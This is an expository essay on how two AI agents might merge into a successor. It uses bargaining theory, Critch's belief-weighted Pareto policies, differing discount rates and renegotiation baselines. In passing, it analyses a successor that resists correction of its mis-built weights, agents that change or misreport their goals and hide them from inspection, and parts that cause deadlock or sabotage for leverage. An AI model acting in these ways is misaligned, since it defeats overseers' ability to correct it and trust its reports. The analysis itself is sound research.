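The case for a stable bargain requires more than agreed weights. A and B must have the same beliefs, or a fixed weighted sum may not deliver what each expected. They must also discount the future at the same rate. Jackson and Yariv prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that if people's time preferences differ at all, any efficient way of combining them is time inconsistent unless one person dictates. Millner and Heal (2018) reply in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* that this confuses time consistency with other properties. The frontier must also be curved, as the quarter-circle is, or the weights may not pick out a single point.

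The founders also need utility functions explicit enough to add together, and each must be able to check the other's. An agent that could get better terms by misreporting its goals has a reason to do so, and it might change its goals before the merger to make the false report true. Agents that can't rule this out may prefer a successor in which each side's part keeps some control.

Lastly, the successor must be what the founders agreed to build. Suppose a mistake in construction gave it weights of 0.60 and 0.40. It would then give A 69% instead of 76%. It would also judge any proposal to correct the mistake by the wrong weights, so it would resist the correction just as a correctly built successor would resist changes to the agreed bargain.

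## When does a fixed set of weights fail to carry out the original deal?

A merged agent with fixed weights keeps to its plan, but some founding bargains can't be written as a fixed weighted sum. This happens when the founders want chance to decide between them, when they disagree about the facts, or when one is more patient than the other. They can still agree on a deal and build an agent to carry it out, but if that agent later recalculated the best compromise, it would often overturn the deal.

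### A coin toss between two goals

In an example from Dai's 2008 message on voluntary mergers, one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its product, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both would fail if they fought a ruinous war or took half the universe each, so they have something to gain from a deal.

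Suppose a merged agent with all their resources would have a 95% chance of reaching the paperclip goal if it tried, and a 90% chance of reaching the staple goal.

| What the merged agent does | Paperclip AI's expected utility | Staple AI's expected utility | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pursues paperclips | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Pursues staples | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0.475 | 0.45 | 0.925 |

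An agent that maximises the sum will pursue paperclips. The staple AI can foresee this, so it will refuse to merge. Both AIs might accept the coin toss, but the merged agent would never prefer it, because a gamble's expected utility is never higher than the utility of its best outcome.

Adjusting the weights doesn't solve the problem. With weights of about 0.486 for the paperclip AI and 0.514 for the staple AI, the merged agent is indifferent between paperclips, staples and the coin toss. It might toss the coin, but it has no reason to, and a slight change in the odds would make it pursue one goal outright. Because the Pareto frontier is a straight line, no choice of weights makes a point in the middle the only optimum. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) suggests altering the utility functions very slightly so that the frontier curves.

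Dai concluded that two AIs that are rational by the standard theory may be willing to merge only into an AI that is not rational by that theory. The theory describes how an individual should decide, while a merged agent has to represent a group.

The odds an AI will accept depend on what it could get without a deal, although Dai also assumed that each AI would insist on a chance close to 50%. Suppose a war would give the paperclip AI a 50% chance of success, the staple AI a 20% chance, and a 30% chance of ruining both. Suppose also that a merged agent is certain to reach whichever goal it pursues. If p is the chance that the coin favours paperclips, the Nash solution maximises (p − 0.5)(1 − p − 0.2), which gives p = 0.65. The outside options now determine the coin's bias instead of determining the weights. If someone recalculated the bias after the merger but before the toss, when neither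 side could fight, the answer would be 0.5.

If the AIs toss the coin while they still hold their own resources, the loser has a reason to renege, as the AI researcher Richard Ngo has remarked. A staple AI that has just lost the toss has no chance under the deal but a 20% chance in a war. The AIs can avoid this by first handing everything to a mechanism they both trust, which then tosses the coin and builds an agent with the winner's utility function. In Critch's model, the machine itself can draw a random number before it receives any information, use it to choose between two policies, and then follow the chosen policy permanently.

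### Why the loser can't demand another toss

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, tells a story about a mother with two children and one indivisible treat. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. After the toss, the losing child points out that she still prefers tossing a coin to handing over the treat, so she ought to toss again. The mother refuses because the child has already had a fair chance.

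The child assumes that the mother should choose as if the first toss had never happened. Decision theorists call this assumption consequentialism, in a narrower sense than the one used in ethics. Under it, the decision-maker always ignores the past and considers only the options that remain. The mother in Machina's example doesn't follow this rule, because she wanted a fair procedure and the past toss made the procedure fair.

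A merged agent could handle the same demand in two ways. The first is to become a single-goal maximiser once the coin has landed. If the coin favoured paperclips, the agent would refuse another toss, because that would halve its chance of reaching the paperclip goal. It wouldn't need to remember the first toss to do this.

Alternatively, the merged agent could go on valuing fairness, for example by maximising the product of the two AIs' chances of success. Before the toss, a fair coin gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while choosing either goal outright gives 0. Once the coin has favoured paperclips, the chances are 1 and 0, so their product is 0, but a new toss would bring it back to 0.25. An agent that calculates from the present chances will therefore toss again after every result and never make anything.

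The agent can avoid this by calculating the chances as they stood at the start. If it always honours the first toss, the product of the two AIs' chances is 0.25. If it tosses again only when staples lose, the staple AI's chance rises to 0.75 and the product falls to 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19. If it tosses again whoever loses, the product is still 0.25 and the second toss is wasted. Granting the loser's request is therefore either unfair or pointless. Unlike the single-goal maximiser, though, this agent has to remember that the toss took place.

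### Should a merged agent obey the independence axiom?

An agent that prefers a coin toss between two prizes to getting either one for certain violates the independence axiom, one of the conditions from which theorists derive expected utility. Under the axiom, anyone who prefers X to Y must also prefer a gamble between X and a third prize Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.

The AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant rejects the axiom because it conflicts with fairness. His example is a married couple choosing where to live. The wife prefers Atlanta and the husband prefers Boston. His preference is strong enough that they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But there is an 80% chance that he will get a job offer in California, which would be far better for him and no better than Boston for her. They agree to take the offer if it comes and to move to Atlanta if it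 doesn't.

The illustrative numbers below produce this pattern if the couple maximises the product of their expected utilities. California is worth 10 to the husband and 3 to the wife.

| Plan | Husband | Wife | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlanta for certain | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Boston for certain | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 8.4 | 3.4 | 28.6 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 9.2 | 3.0 | 27.6 |

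If the offer doesn't come, the couple is left with the first two rows. A couple that recalculated would now choose Boston, and the wife would lose what she had received in return for agreeing to California. Garrabrant thinks they should still move to Atlanta. The husband had an 80% chance of a very good outcome, and the plan was fair because the wife would get her way if that outcome didn't happen. Agents that behave like this are called updateless. They follow the policy they would have chosen in advance, even after learning which possibilities didn't happen.

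One objection is that if the couple could transfer benefits freely, both could do better by living in Boston and having the husband compensate the wife. Garrabrant assumes that no such compensation is possible, which is why the example concerns a decision as large as where to spend a lifetime. Merging AIs that can divide resources finely would need this kind of fairness less than AIs with all-or-nothing goals, such as Dai's.

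Another reply keeps the axiom and describes the outcomes more fully. "Atlanta after losing the chance of California" is then a different outcome from "Atlanta", and the couple can assign it a higher utility. Similarly, a merged agent could value "paperclips after a fair toss" above "paperclips without one". It would then be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser and would not want to toss again. But the axiom would then rule out very little, since anyone can excuse a violation by splitting one outcome into two.

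The essay *On The Independence Axiom* goes further than Garrabrant and suggests that the agents least inclined to change how they decide may be ones that violate the axiom. A merged agent must let the past toss affect what it does now, whether the toss appears in its decision rule or in its list of outcomes.

### When the founders disagree about the facts

The case for fixed weights assumed that the founders have the same beliefs. Dai gives an example of what can go wrong if they don't. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 units of utility and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind.

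If the two AIs stay separate, each will try its own guess, expecting 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If they merge into an agent that averages their beliefs, it will give each guess a 45% chance. An attempt is then worth only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, so the merged agent tries neither guess. Both AIs can foresee this and will refuse to merge.

Critch worked out what the merged agent should do instead. If a policy is Pareto-optimal by the founders' own beliefs, then it must have two features. It uses each founder's beliefs to judge how well an action serves that founder's goals, and it shifts weight over time towards the founder whose beliefs better predict what the agent observes. If the agent has observed o, the weights it should now use are in the ratio

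wA PA(o) : wB PB(o),

where wA and wB are the starting weights, and PA(o) and PB(o) are the probabilities that A and B originally gave to those observations, given the agent's actions.

At the start, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises wA times A's expected utility plus wB times B's. Each founder's expected utility is a sum, over everything the agent might observe, of the founder's probability for an observation times the utility the founder expects if it occurs. The agent can choose its response to each observation separately, so after observing o it has to maximise the terms for o, in which A's utility carries the factor wA PA(o) and B's carries wB PB(o). If the founders have the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel and the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

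In the safe example, such an agent could try both combinations and use the contents for the goals of whichever AI had guessed right. Each AI would then expect 2.7, the same as if it had acted alone.

### Betting on the colour of a cake

Critch illustrates the theorem with two people, Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each would then expect 0.9 × 30 = 27, while an even split would give each 20.

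If the weights start equal, a red cake shifts them to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it all to Bob scores 3, so the robot gives it to Alice, as agreed. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves that no fixed weights could produce this result.

| Alice's weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
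| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed below 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Fixed between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Fixed above 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |
| Starts at 1/2 and shifts | Gives it to whoever was right | 27 | 27 |

At exactly 1/3, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob. It could use the colour to break the tie, but Alice would still expect no more than 20. The same is true of Bob at 2/3.

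Suppose an outsider to the agreement sees that the cake is red. Splitting it would give a total of 40, while giving it all to Alice would give her 30 and Bob nothing. Everyone now agrees on the colour, and having been right about it doesn't make Alice more deserving. An outsider who judged only the remaining options would cancel the bet and split the cake, and Bob would agree. But if Alice and Bob had expected this, the bet would have been worthless, and each would have expected 20 from the start instead of 27.

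Critch and Russell suggest that making such bets explicit could help negotiators reach agreement, as long as the parties are still willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled. The outside options don't guarantee this, because they affect only the starting weights. A founder who loses a bet can end up with far less than it could have secured alone, and would then want to leave if the founders still existed separately.

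Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent of this kind and measured how the losing side's prospects changed. The agent moves around a grid on behalf of two principals, the parties it serves. The first wants it to reach goal 1 and believes its moves always succeed. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ground is slippery, so moves fail 20% of the time.

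In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent set out for goal 2. The first principal considered each success certain and the second considered it 80% likely, so each one multiplied the first principal's weight relative to the second's by 1/0.8 = 1.25. After eight successes this relative weight had grown about sixfold, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In simulations based on the second principal's beliefs, that principal's expected reward stayed high until the turn and then fell sharply. In a slippery world, the agent slipped on its first move. The first principal had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to 0 at once and could never recover. Desai and colleagues ran the test because parties in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating.

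### Would the merged agent cancel the bet itself?

An agent built on Critch's theorem would keep to its plan for the same reason as an agent with fixed weights. Mathematically, it behaves like a single agent that is unsure which of two worlds it lives in. In one world, A's beliefs are true and A's goals are the right ones to pursue. In the other, B's are. The starting weights are the agent's initial probabilities for the two worlds, and it updates them by the ordinary rules of probability as evidence comes in.

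But the agent is treating evidence about the world as evidence about what to value. Critch grants that philosophers often regard this as a confusion, and suggests that to a person who reasoned this way it might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question. A merged agent that learned to separate facts from values could decide that the colour of a cake has no bearing on whose goals matter. If it then restored the original weights, it would cancel every bet the founders had made.

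A stronger reason to cancel a bet is that the agent may know more than the founders did. Suppose it learns, before seeing the cake, that red and green are equally likely. By its probabilities, the bet gives Alice and Bob an average of 15 each, while an even split would give them 20 each. Pitis (2023) makes this objection to Desai and colleagues' scheme in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, arguing that the bargain is bad for the group if the agent is better informed than the people it serves.

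Cancelling the bet at that point is different from cancelling it after the cake has turned out red, because neither side has lost yet. If Alice and Bob accepted the agent's evidence, they would both want to call the bet off. Critch's model largely leaves out this possibility by assuming that the founders already know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own. Real founders might have private information, and Critch suggests that one of them could give up some weight in exchange for what the other knows. They could sensibly share their evidence first and bet only on any remaining disagreement. They could also agree in advance on what evidence would cancel a bet, making cancellation part of the bargain.

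### When one founder is more patient

Founders with identical beliefs can still differ in how much they care about the future. Jackson and Yariv describe two people, Constantine and Patience, who choose the option with the higher total utility. Constantine multiplies the value of a payoff by 0.5 for each day of delay, while Patience multiplies it by 0.8. Offered 10 units each today or 15 each tomorrow, they compare 10 + 10 = 20 with 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 and take the 10 units today.

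If both payoffs are a day further off, the 10 is worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 to the pair and the 15 is worth 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. The next day, they add up their utilities again, get 20 for the 10 and 19.5 for the 15, and take the 10. Either of them alone would have stuck to a plan. The pair is inconsistent because Constantine's impatience counts for less in decisions about later days, and then counts in full once those days arrive.

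The effect can be severe. In Pitis's example, an agent chooses between work and play each period and adds up two objectives. Play is worth 0.5 each time, with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Value at the start |
| --- | --- |
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

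The agent plays once, planning to work from then on. In the next period it faces the same table and plays again. It repeats this forever and ends up with the worst of the four plans, although it chose the best one every time.

Millner and Heal show that the plan made at the start remains the best plan if each founder's weight after t periods is proportional to its starting weight times its discount factor to the power t. Suppose A's starting weight is wA and its discount factor is 0.9. At the start, A's utility five periods ahead counts for wA × 0.9⁵. When that period arrives, A's utility function no longer discounts it, so A's weight must have shrunk by the same factor for the agent to rank its options as it did at the start. If B's discount factor is 0.5 and the two start with equal weights, the ratio of A's weight to B's after five periods is 0.9⁵ : 0.5⁵, or about 19 to 1.

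In Pitis's example, the weights become 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work after one period of play. Playing once more and then working is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent starts work as planned.

Millner and Heal answer Jackson and Yariv's theorem in this way. The theorem applies to groups that judge the future the same way at every date, so their weights can't change. Millner and Heal also question Jackson and Yariv's experiments, in which three quarters of subjects who chose for a group favoured immediate payoffs and fewer than 2% chose consistently. The subjects made one-off choices between fixed streams of payoffs, so nobody could make a plan and later abandon it.

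### What a reset costs

Suppose A and B have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 and divide one unit of resources in every period. Each one's utility in a period is again the square root of its share. The table shows A's share under the changing weights.

| Periods since the merger | A's share if the weights start equal | A's share if B's weight starts at twice A's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
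| 1 | 76% | 45% |
| 2 | 91% | 72% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 98.9% |

The impatient founder, B, gets more at first, and the patient founder, A, gets nearly everything later. Both can gain from this. If B's weight starts at twice A's and then declines, the discounted totals are 8.97 for A and 1.45 for B. If the merged agent instead reset the weights to be equal in every period, it would split the resources evenly, and the totals would be 7.07 for A and 1.41 for B.

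After five periods, however, the arrangement looks very unfair to B, which gets about 1% of the resources. A merged agent that went back to the starting weights would give B 80% again. B would then have had its large early share without the small later shares that were meant to offset it. If the agent did this in every period, A's total would be only 4.47, less than A would have received from even splits throughout.

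Millner and Heal tell a similar story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, Bertha has more money left, so a planner who ignores the past transfers some of her savings to Ada. Millner and Heal think most people would find this unfair to Bertha.

They consider resetting more realistic when different people decide at different times, as when each generation of citizens chooses how much oil to extract. A merged agent is like the twins in that its founders are the same two parties throughout, but like the citizens in that the founders are gone when it makes later decisions. If fairness to the founders is what matters, their absence doesn't cancel the exchange they made.

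Pitis is less willing to let the first period settle everything, since preferences change and people shouldn't be stuck carrying out their ancestors' wishes. The proposal is to discount past preferences gradually, so that the original plan determines nearly everything at first and matters less over time. In a version of the work-and-play example where tastes change, an agent retains 98% of the accumulated weights at each step and takes the rest from current preferences. It still achieves 3.198 of the original planner's possible 3.200, because the original planner cares little about the distant future.

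Founders who expected to learn more about their own goals might want a reset like this. They would have to put it in the founding bargain and choose starting weights that accounted for it. An unplanned reset would take from the founder who was due to benefit later.

### Carrying the weights forward

The same rule covers all these cases: the agent must act on the weights that its history has produced and must not work them out afresh. When a coin decides between two goals, the losing side's weight becomes 0. Otherwise, after t periods in which the agent has observed o, A's weight is proportional to

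wA × PA(o) × βAᵗ,

where βA is A's discount factor, and B's weight follows the same formula. The changes can offset each other. If A's greater patience has moved the weights to 19 to 1, but B's beliefs have predicted the agent's observations 19 times as well as A's, the weights are equal again.

The agent needs very little memory to do this. Pitis shows that with different discount rates, one extra number per objective is enough, and the agent can update it at every step. Bets work the same way, since each new observation multiplies a founder's weight by the probability that founder assigned to it.

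However, no one can tell from the current weights alone how they came about. A ratio of 19 to 1 could result from five periods of unequal patience, a bet that B lost, or tampering. Anyone checking the agent would need the starting weights and a record of what had happened since. Restoring the agent from an early backup could also break the deal, because the old weights would return and B would receive the same benefits twice.

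## If the parts keep separate interests, what replaces the lost disagreement point?

Founders that don't trust a single successor to carry out their bargain may give some control to a part representing each side. Richard Ngo calls this arrangement coalitional agency. The parts can bargain again after the merger, but they no longer have separate resources to fall back on. If they reopen A and B's 76/24 deal, the result depends on which baseline they use instead.

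### Why founders might keep some power

In Ngo's example, two agents, Alice and Bob, each get utility in proportion to their share of a cake. Their Pareto frontier is a straight line, as it was for the paperclip and staple AIs, so a successor with fixed weights will either give all the cake to one of them or be indifferent to how it is divided. One critic replied that an indifferent successor is a good deal, because it can give the cake to whichever agent takes fewer resources to supply. If Alice and Bob each expect to be that agent half the time, both expect slightly more than they would get from an even split.

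Ngo thinks this fails when the parties are not perfectly honest. Each founder has a reason to misreport its costs and, as with the coin toss, whoever gets nothing has a reason to renege. An outsider could also exploit the successor's indifference. If a friend of Alice's sold the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice ate them, the successor might spend Bob's resources to feed Alice.

Ngo therefore suggests that founders bargain over a procedure for making decisions. When two people share a cake by the rule "I cut, you choose", neither needs to know the other's utility function, and the cutter has no reason to lie about their own. A merged agent could give each part sole charge of one type of decision, pick a part at random to make each decision, or have the parts vote. Such a procedure also covers problems nobody foresaw, whereas a deal over outcomes would have to specify what to do in every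 possible situation.

Parts that decide separately may work at cross purposes, and any such outcome is inefficient because it lies inside the Pareto frontier. Ngo compares this inefficiency to the waste that countries accept from democratic competition because they don't trust one person with all the power.

Critics answer that competent agents wouldn't accept a wasteful outcome when a single successor could reach the frontier, and that they wouldn't need to trust each other if they jointly monitored its construction. Ngo replies that monitoring the construction doesn't reveal what the successor will do if its goals lie in a neural network that nobody can interpret.

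Even with explicit utility functions, monitoring wouldn't stop an agent from changing its goals before the merger to get better terms. For example, an agent that had made itself get very angry if it didn't get cake would pass the inspection and get more cake. The two sides could look for each other's original goals in training records, but Ngo expects an agent to be about as good at hiding its goals as an equally capable agent is at finding them. AI systems might also learn to reveal their internals in a way others can check, each on condition that the other does the same. The case for keeping separate parts gets weaker as agents get better at inspecting each other.

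### Bargaining without an exit

After A's outside option is lost, each part still gets some payoff while the parts fail to agree, and these payoffs can serve as a disagreement point even if they are 0.

In the model of haggling that Osborne describes, the parties settle because the talks may collapse, and the disagreement point is what they would get if they do. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared a model of this kind with one in which the parties settle because they are impatient. The second model also leads to the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, but its disagreement point is the parties' inside options.

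During a strike, for example, the inside options are what the workers live on and what the firm earns. A job elsewhere is an outside option, which by Muthoo's principle only sets a minimum on what a worker will accept.

When both pressures are present, the disagreement point lies in between. Suppose A and B get nothing while they talk, and both discount the future at a rate ρ. If talks collapse at a rate λ, a payoff of 0.6 after a collapse counts for

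0.6 × λ/(λ + ρ).

If collapse is a much stronger pressure than impatience, A's disagreement payoff is close to 0.6 and A gets 76% under the Nash solution. If the two rates are equal, the payoff is 0.3 and A gets 62%. If collapse is very unlikely, A gets 50%. After a merger, A can't get the 0.6 if it walks out or if the talks collapse.

Some experimental evidence supports treating an outside option as a minimum. Suppose two people divide $10 and one of them could get $4 elsewhere. If they subtract the $4 first and split the other $6 evenly, that person gets $7. If the $4 is only a minimum, they split the $10 evenly, because $5 is better than leaving. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, compared the two predictions and found that the second performed well against the first.

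However, the theoretical result depends on the rules. If a party can leave immediately after the other refuses its offer, it can present the offer as final. Its threat to leave is then credible in some equilibria but not in others.

### What the parts do while they disagree

Many bargaining models take the payoffs during a disagreement as given. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen point out that in a continuing relationship these payoffs depend on how the parties behave while they disagree. One of their examples is two firms that are integrating.

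Miller and Watson make this behaviour central in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*. In their model, two players negotiate at the start of every round and can pay each other money. If they fail to agree, no money changes hands, and they follow a fallback for that round and negotiate again in the next. The fallback must be self-enforcing, but it can be wasteful, as strikes and lockouts are.

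In a contractual equilibrium, the players always agree on whatever gives them the highest joint payoff that they can enforce. They then divide the surplus, which is the difference between this joint payoff and the joint payoff of the fallback. Player i receives

yᵢ + πᵢ × surplus,

where yᵢ is the player's payoff under the fallback and πᵢ is its bargaining power. The two players' bargaining powers add up to 1.

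This rule changes how punishment works in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gave each player 2. Suppose player 1 has cheated, δ is 0.5 and the players have equal bargaining power. The fallback can be one round of penance, which is worth 0.5 to player 1 and 2.5 to player 2, a total of 3. If they cooperate at once instead, the total is 4. They split the extra 1 evenly, so player 1 ends up with 1 and player 2 with 3. They never carry out the penance, but it determines how much player 1 gives up.

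Negotiation also makes the punishment milder. A player that cheats gets 3 in one round and averages 1 afterwards. At δ = 0.5, its discounted average is 2, the same as if it had cooperated. Any less patient player would cheat. Without payments, penance deterred cheating down to δ = 1/3.

Miller and Watson argue that the literature on renegotiation-proofness covers whether the players would jointly switch to another agreement, but not what they would do if they tried to negotiate and failed. In Miller and Watson's terms, this literature requires the players to behave the same way whether they agree or not. Agreeing then creates no surplus to divide, so bargaining power plays no role. But in a contractual equilibrium, bargaining power affects even the total payoff the players can achieve, because it changes which punishments they can enforce.

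Miller and Watson prove that every two-player game of this kind with finitely many actions has a contractual equilibrium, however impatient the players are. The result depends on payments that are worth the same to both players. The parts of a merged agent might compensate each other with computing time or raw materials, but if their utilities have diminishing returns, as A's and B's do, the part that gives up resources may lose more utility than the other gains. Miller and Watson's main lesson still applies to parts that control separate actions. One has to know what each part would do during a deadlock to predict how they would renegotiate.

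### Four possible baselines

The founders could record their original disagreement point, (0.6, 0), as a founding point and have the parts bargain as if it still applied. The parts could instead bargain from the present compromise, so that neither can end up worse off than it is now. They could also bargain from deadlock, in which they agree on nothing and the resources go unused, or from what each would get if the union collapsed now.

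*Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of the economist James Buchanan's *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), develops the last of these ideas for societies. People compare their position with what they could expect from a new social contract, which Buchanan calls their renegotiation expectations. An Econlib essay describes these as the net benefits a person could get by renegotiating now, starting from a new state of anarchy.

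In Buchanan's example, two people would get 10 and 2 in anarchy. They make peace and get 15 and 7, a gain of 5 each. Later, the richer person comes to think that anarchy would now give each of them 6. The peace still holds, but the richer person may accept 13 and 9 to make it more secure. A full recalculation from (6, 6) would divide the surplus of 10 evenly and leave each person with 11, so Buchanan's split of 13 and 9 is halfway between the original terms and the recalculated ones.

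The richer person has a reason to give something up only if the old contract might fail. In Buchanan's version with three people and a state that enforces the contract, the richest person won't volunteer a reduction as long as they believe the state can and will protect the existing shares. Similarly, if the merged agent reliably enforces the founding bargain, A's part can ignore what would happen in a collapse.

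Buchanan also distinguishes people's wealth from their abilities. Someone who has inherited land may lose it in anarchy, while a physically or intellectually capable person keeps an advantage. For a part of a merged agent, a share that only the founding bargain protects is like land, while ability is whatever the part could still do after a collapse, such as operating machinery that no other part understands. Such abilities could favour either side, whatever the founders' original strengths were.

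The table shows the Nash solution for each baseline, both with the original unit of resources and after the merged agent's resources have grown to 4 units. It also includes fixed weights for comparison.

| Baseline | A's share of 1 unit | A's share of 4 units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None: the merged agent applies fixed weights | 76% | 76% |
| Founding point, (0.6, 0) | 76% | 62% |
| Present compromise, (0.873, 0.488) | 76% | 59% |
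| Deadlock worth 0 to both | 50% | 50% |
| Collapse that would leave both equally well off | 50% | 50% |
| Collapse in which B could secure 36% and A nothing | 24% | 24% |

With the original resources, renegotiating from the founding point repeats the old calculation. Starting from the present compromise also gives 76%, because that compromise already lies on the frontier. A's part loses from renegotiation only if the parts start from deadlock or from a collapse that is less favourable to it than the founding point was.

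The other baselines give different divisions once the total grows. With 4 units, the frontier becomes uA² + uB² = 4. From the founding point, the Nash solution satisfies 2uA² − 0.6uA − 4 = 0, so uA ≈ 1.572 and A gets 62% of the units. The 0.6 that A could once have secured matters less when there is more to share.

This assumes the founders recorded a payoff. If they had instead recorded that A could secure 36% of the total, whatever its size, A's disagreement payoff would be the square root of 1.44, or 1.2, and its share would still be 76%. The founders would have to say which they meant, and they might disagree. A would argue that its holdings would have grown even without the merger, while B would argue that the growth came from the merger.

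The present compromise is ambiguous in a similar way. If it means that the parts keep their old payoffs of 0.873 and 0.488 while the 3 new units lie idle, A gets 59%. If it means that the merged agent applies its old weights to the new resources until the parts agree otherwise, the compromise is again on the frontier and A keeps 76%.

Founders who foresaw the growth would do better to agree on the split in advance. Suppose they thought 1 unit and 4 units equally likely, and A's outside option was 0.6 in either case. Applying the Nash solution in advance would give A 66% either way. Recalculating afterwards from the founding point would give A 76% of 1 unit or 62% of 4 units. Compared with agreeing in advance, this would barely change A's expected utility, from 1.221 to 1.222, but would lower B's from 0.871 to 0.862.

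### Why the route matters

With 4 units, bargaining from the founding point gives 62% and from the present compromise 59%, even though the present compromise was itself reached by bargaining from the founding point. Under the Nash solution, a deal reached in two stages can differ from one reached all at once.

The game theorist Ehud Kalai proposed an axiom in 1977 that rules this out. It applies when every outcome in a small bargaining problem is also available in a larger one with the same disagreement point. The parties should get the same result whether they solve the larger problem directly or first solve the smaller one and use its solution as the disagreement point for the larger one (Rachmilevitch 2012, *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*).

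Proportional solutions satisfy this axiom. They raise the parties' payoffs from the disagreement point in fixed proportions until the payoffs reach the frontier. If A and B gain equally from (0.6, 0), their payoffs move along the line uA = uB + 0.6. With 1 unit, they stop at (0.940, 0.340), which gives A 88%. With 4 units, they stop at (1.682, 1.082), which gives A 71%. Both points are on the same line, so the parts reach the second point whether or not they stop at the first.

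However, equal gains have no meaning until the two utility functions are on a common scale. If A's utilities were all multiplied by 2, the same rule would give A 45% of the 4 units instead of 71%. The Nash solution doesn't change when either utility function is rescaled, but under a proportional rule, a merging agent that could choose the units of its own utility function could easily cheat.

Rachmilevitch shows that proportional solutions also let the parties sign an interim agreement that benefits both without changing the final deal. Suppose the founders don't know whether they will have 1 unit or 4, and worry that the talks may collapse before they find out. Under the equal-gains rule, they could agree on (0.8, 0.2) as interim protection. Each founder gains 0.2 over (0.6, 0), so the agreement changes neither final deal. Under the Nash solution, any interim agreement better for both than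 (0.6, 0) would change at least one of the final deals, so the founders might refuse to sign it.

Kalai's axiom doesn't protect A from every change of baseline. If the parts renegotiated from a deadlock worth 0 to both, the equal-gains rule would also give them 50% each.

The route matters even more if the resources grow gradually. Suppose the parts renegotiate after every tiny increase, each time using their current payoffs as the baseline. The Nash solution then splits each increase evenly, whatever the parts already have. A would keep 0.76 of the original unit and get 1.5 of the 3 new ones, so its share would fall to 57%.

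| How A and B reach a deal over 4 units | A's share under the Nash solution | A's share under equal gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One bargain from the founding point | 62% | 71% |
| A bargain over 1 unit, then another over all 4 | 59% | 71% |
| A new bargain after every tiny increase | 57% | 71% |

Esteban and Sákovics also build an agreement out of many partial ones. Their rule assigns a disagreement point to every set of possible outcomes, based on how the parties' conflict over that set would end. As partial agreements narrow what remains in dispute, the disagreement point changes too, and the final deal is the limit of the sequence of partial agreements. This approach suits parts whose relative power depends on what they are arguing about.

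Machine learning already has an algorithm that resets the disagreement point at every step. In multi-task learning, one neural network learns several tasks, and a parameter change that improves performance on one task may worsen it on another. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon et al., 2022) introduced Nash-MTL, which treats each small parameter change as a bargain between the tasks. Without an agreement, the parameters stay as they are, so the disagreement point is always the network's current state.

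For each task i, Nash-MTL calculates the gradient gᵢ, the direction in which a small change would improve that task fastest. A small change d improves the task by about gᵢ · d, which is larger the more closely d aligns with gᵢ. Among changes of limited size, Nash-MTL chooses the one that maximises the product of these improvements. This change is a weighted sum of the gradients, with each task's weight inversely proportional to its improvement. The weights in A and B's founding bargain were also inversely proportional to their gains, but Nash-MTL recalculates its weights at every step without using any record of what a task gained earlier.

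Later methods keep this baseline but divide the gains differently. FairGrad, from Ban and Ji's *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning* (2024), adds a parameter that sets how much priority the algorithm gives to the task that improves least. At one setting, it gives the same result as Nash-MTL. These algorithms show that continual renegotiation is computationally practical. They don't test whether it would be stable among parts that could lie, block an update or sabotage each other, because the tasks in these systems can't do those things.

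### Who gains from deadlock and sabotage

If deadlock is the baseline, B's part has a reason to cause one. Under the founding bargain, B gets 24% of the original unit, worth 0.488 per round. B's part would get nothing during a deadlock, but the even split that followed would be worth 0.707 per round. With a discount factor of 0.95, B's part would gain overall even if the deadlock lasted seven rounds. This works only if B's part can veto the use of the resources. If the merged agent kept to the last agreed plan while the parts argued, a refusal by B's part to cooperate would change nothing.

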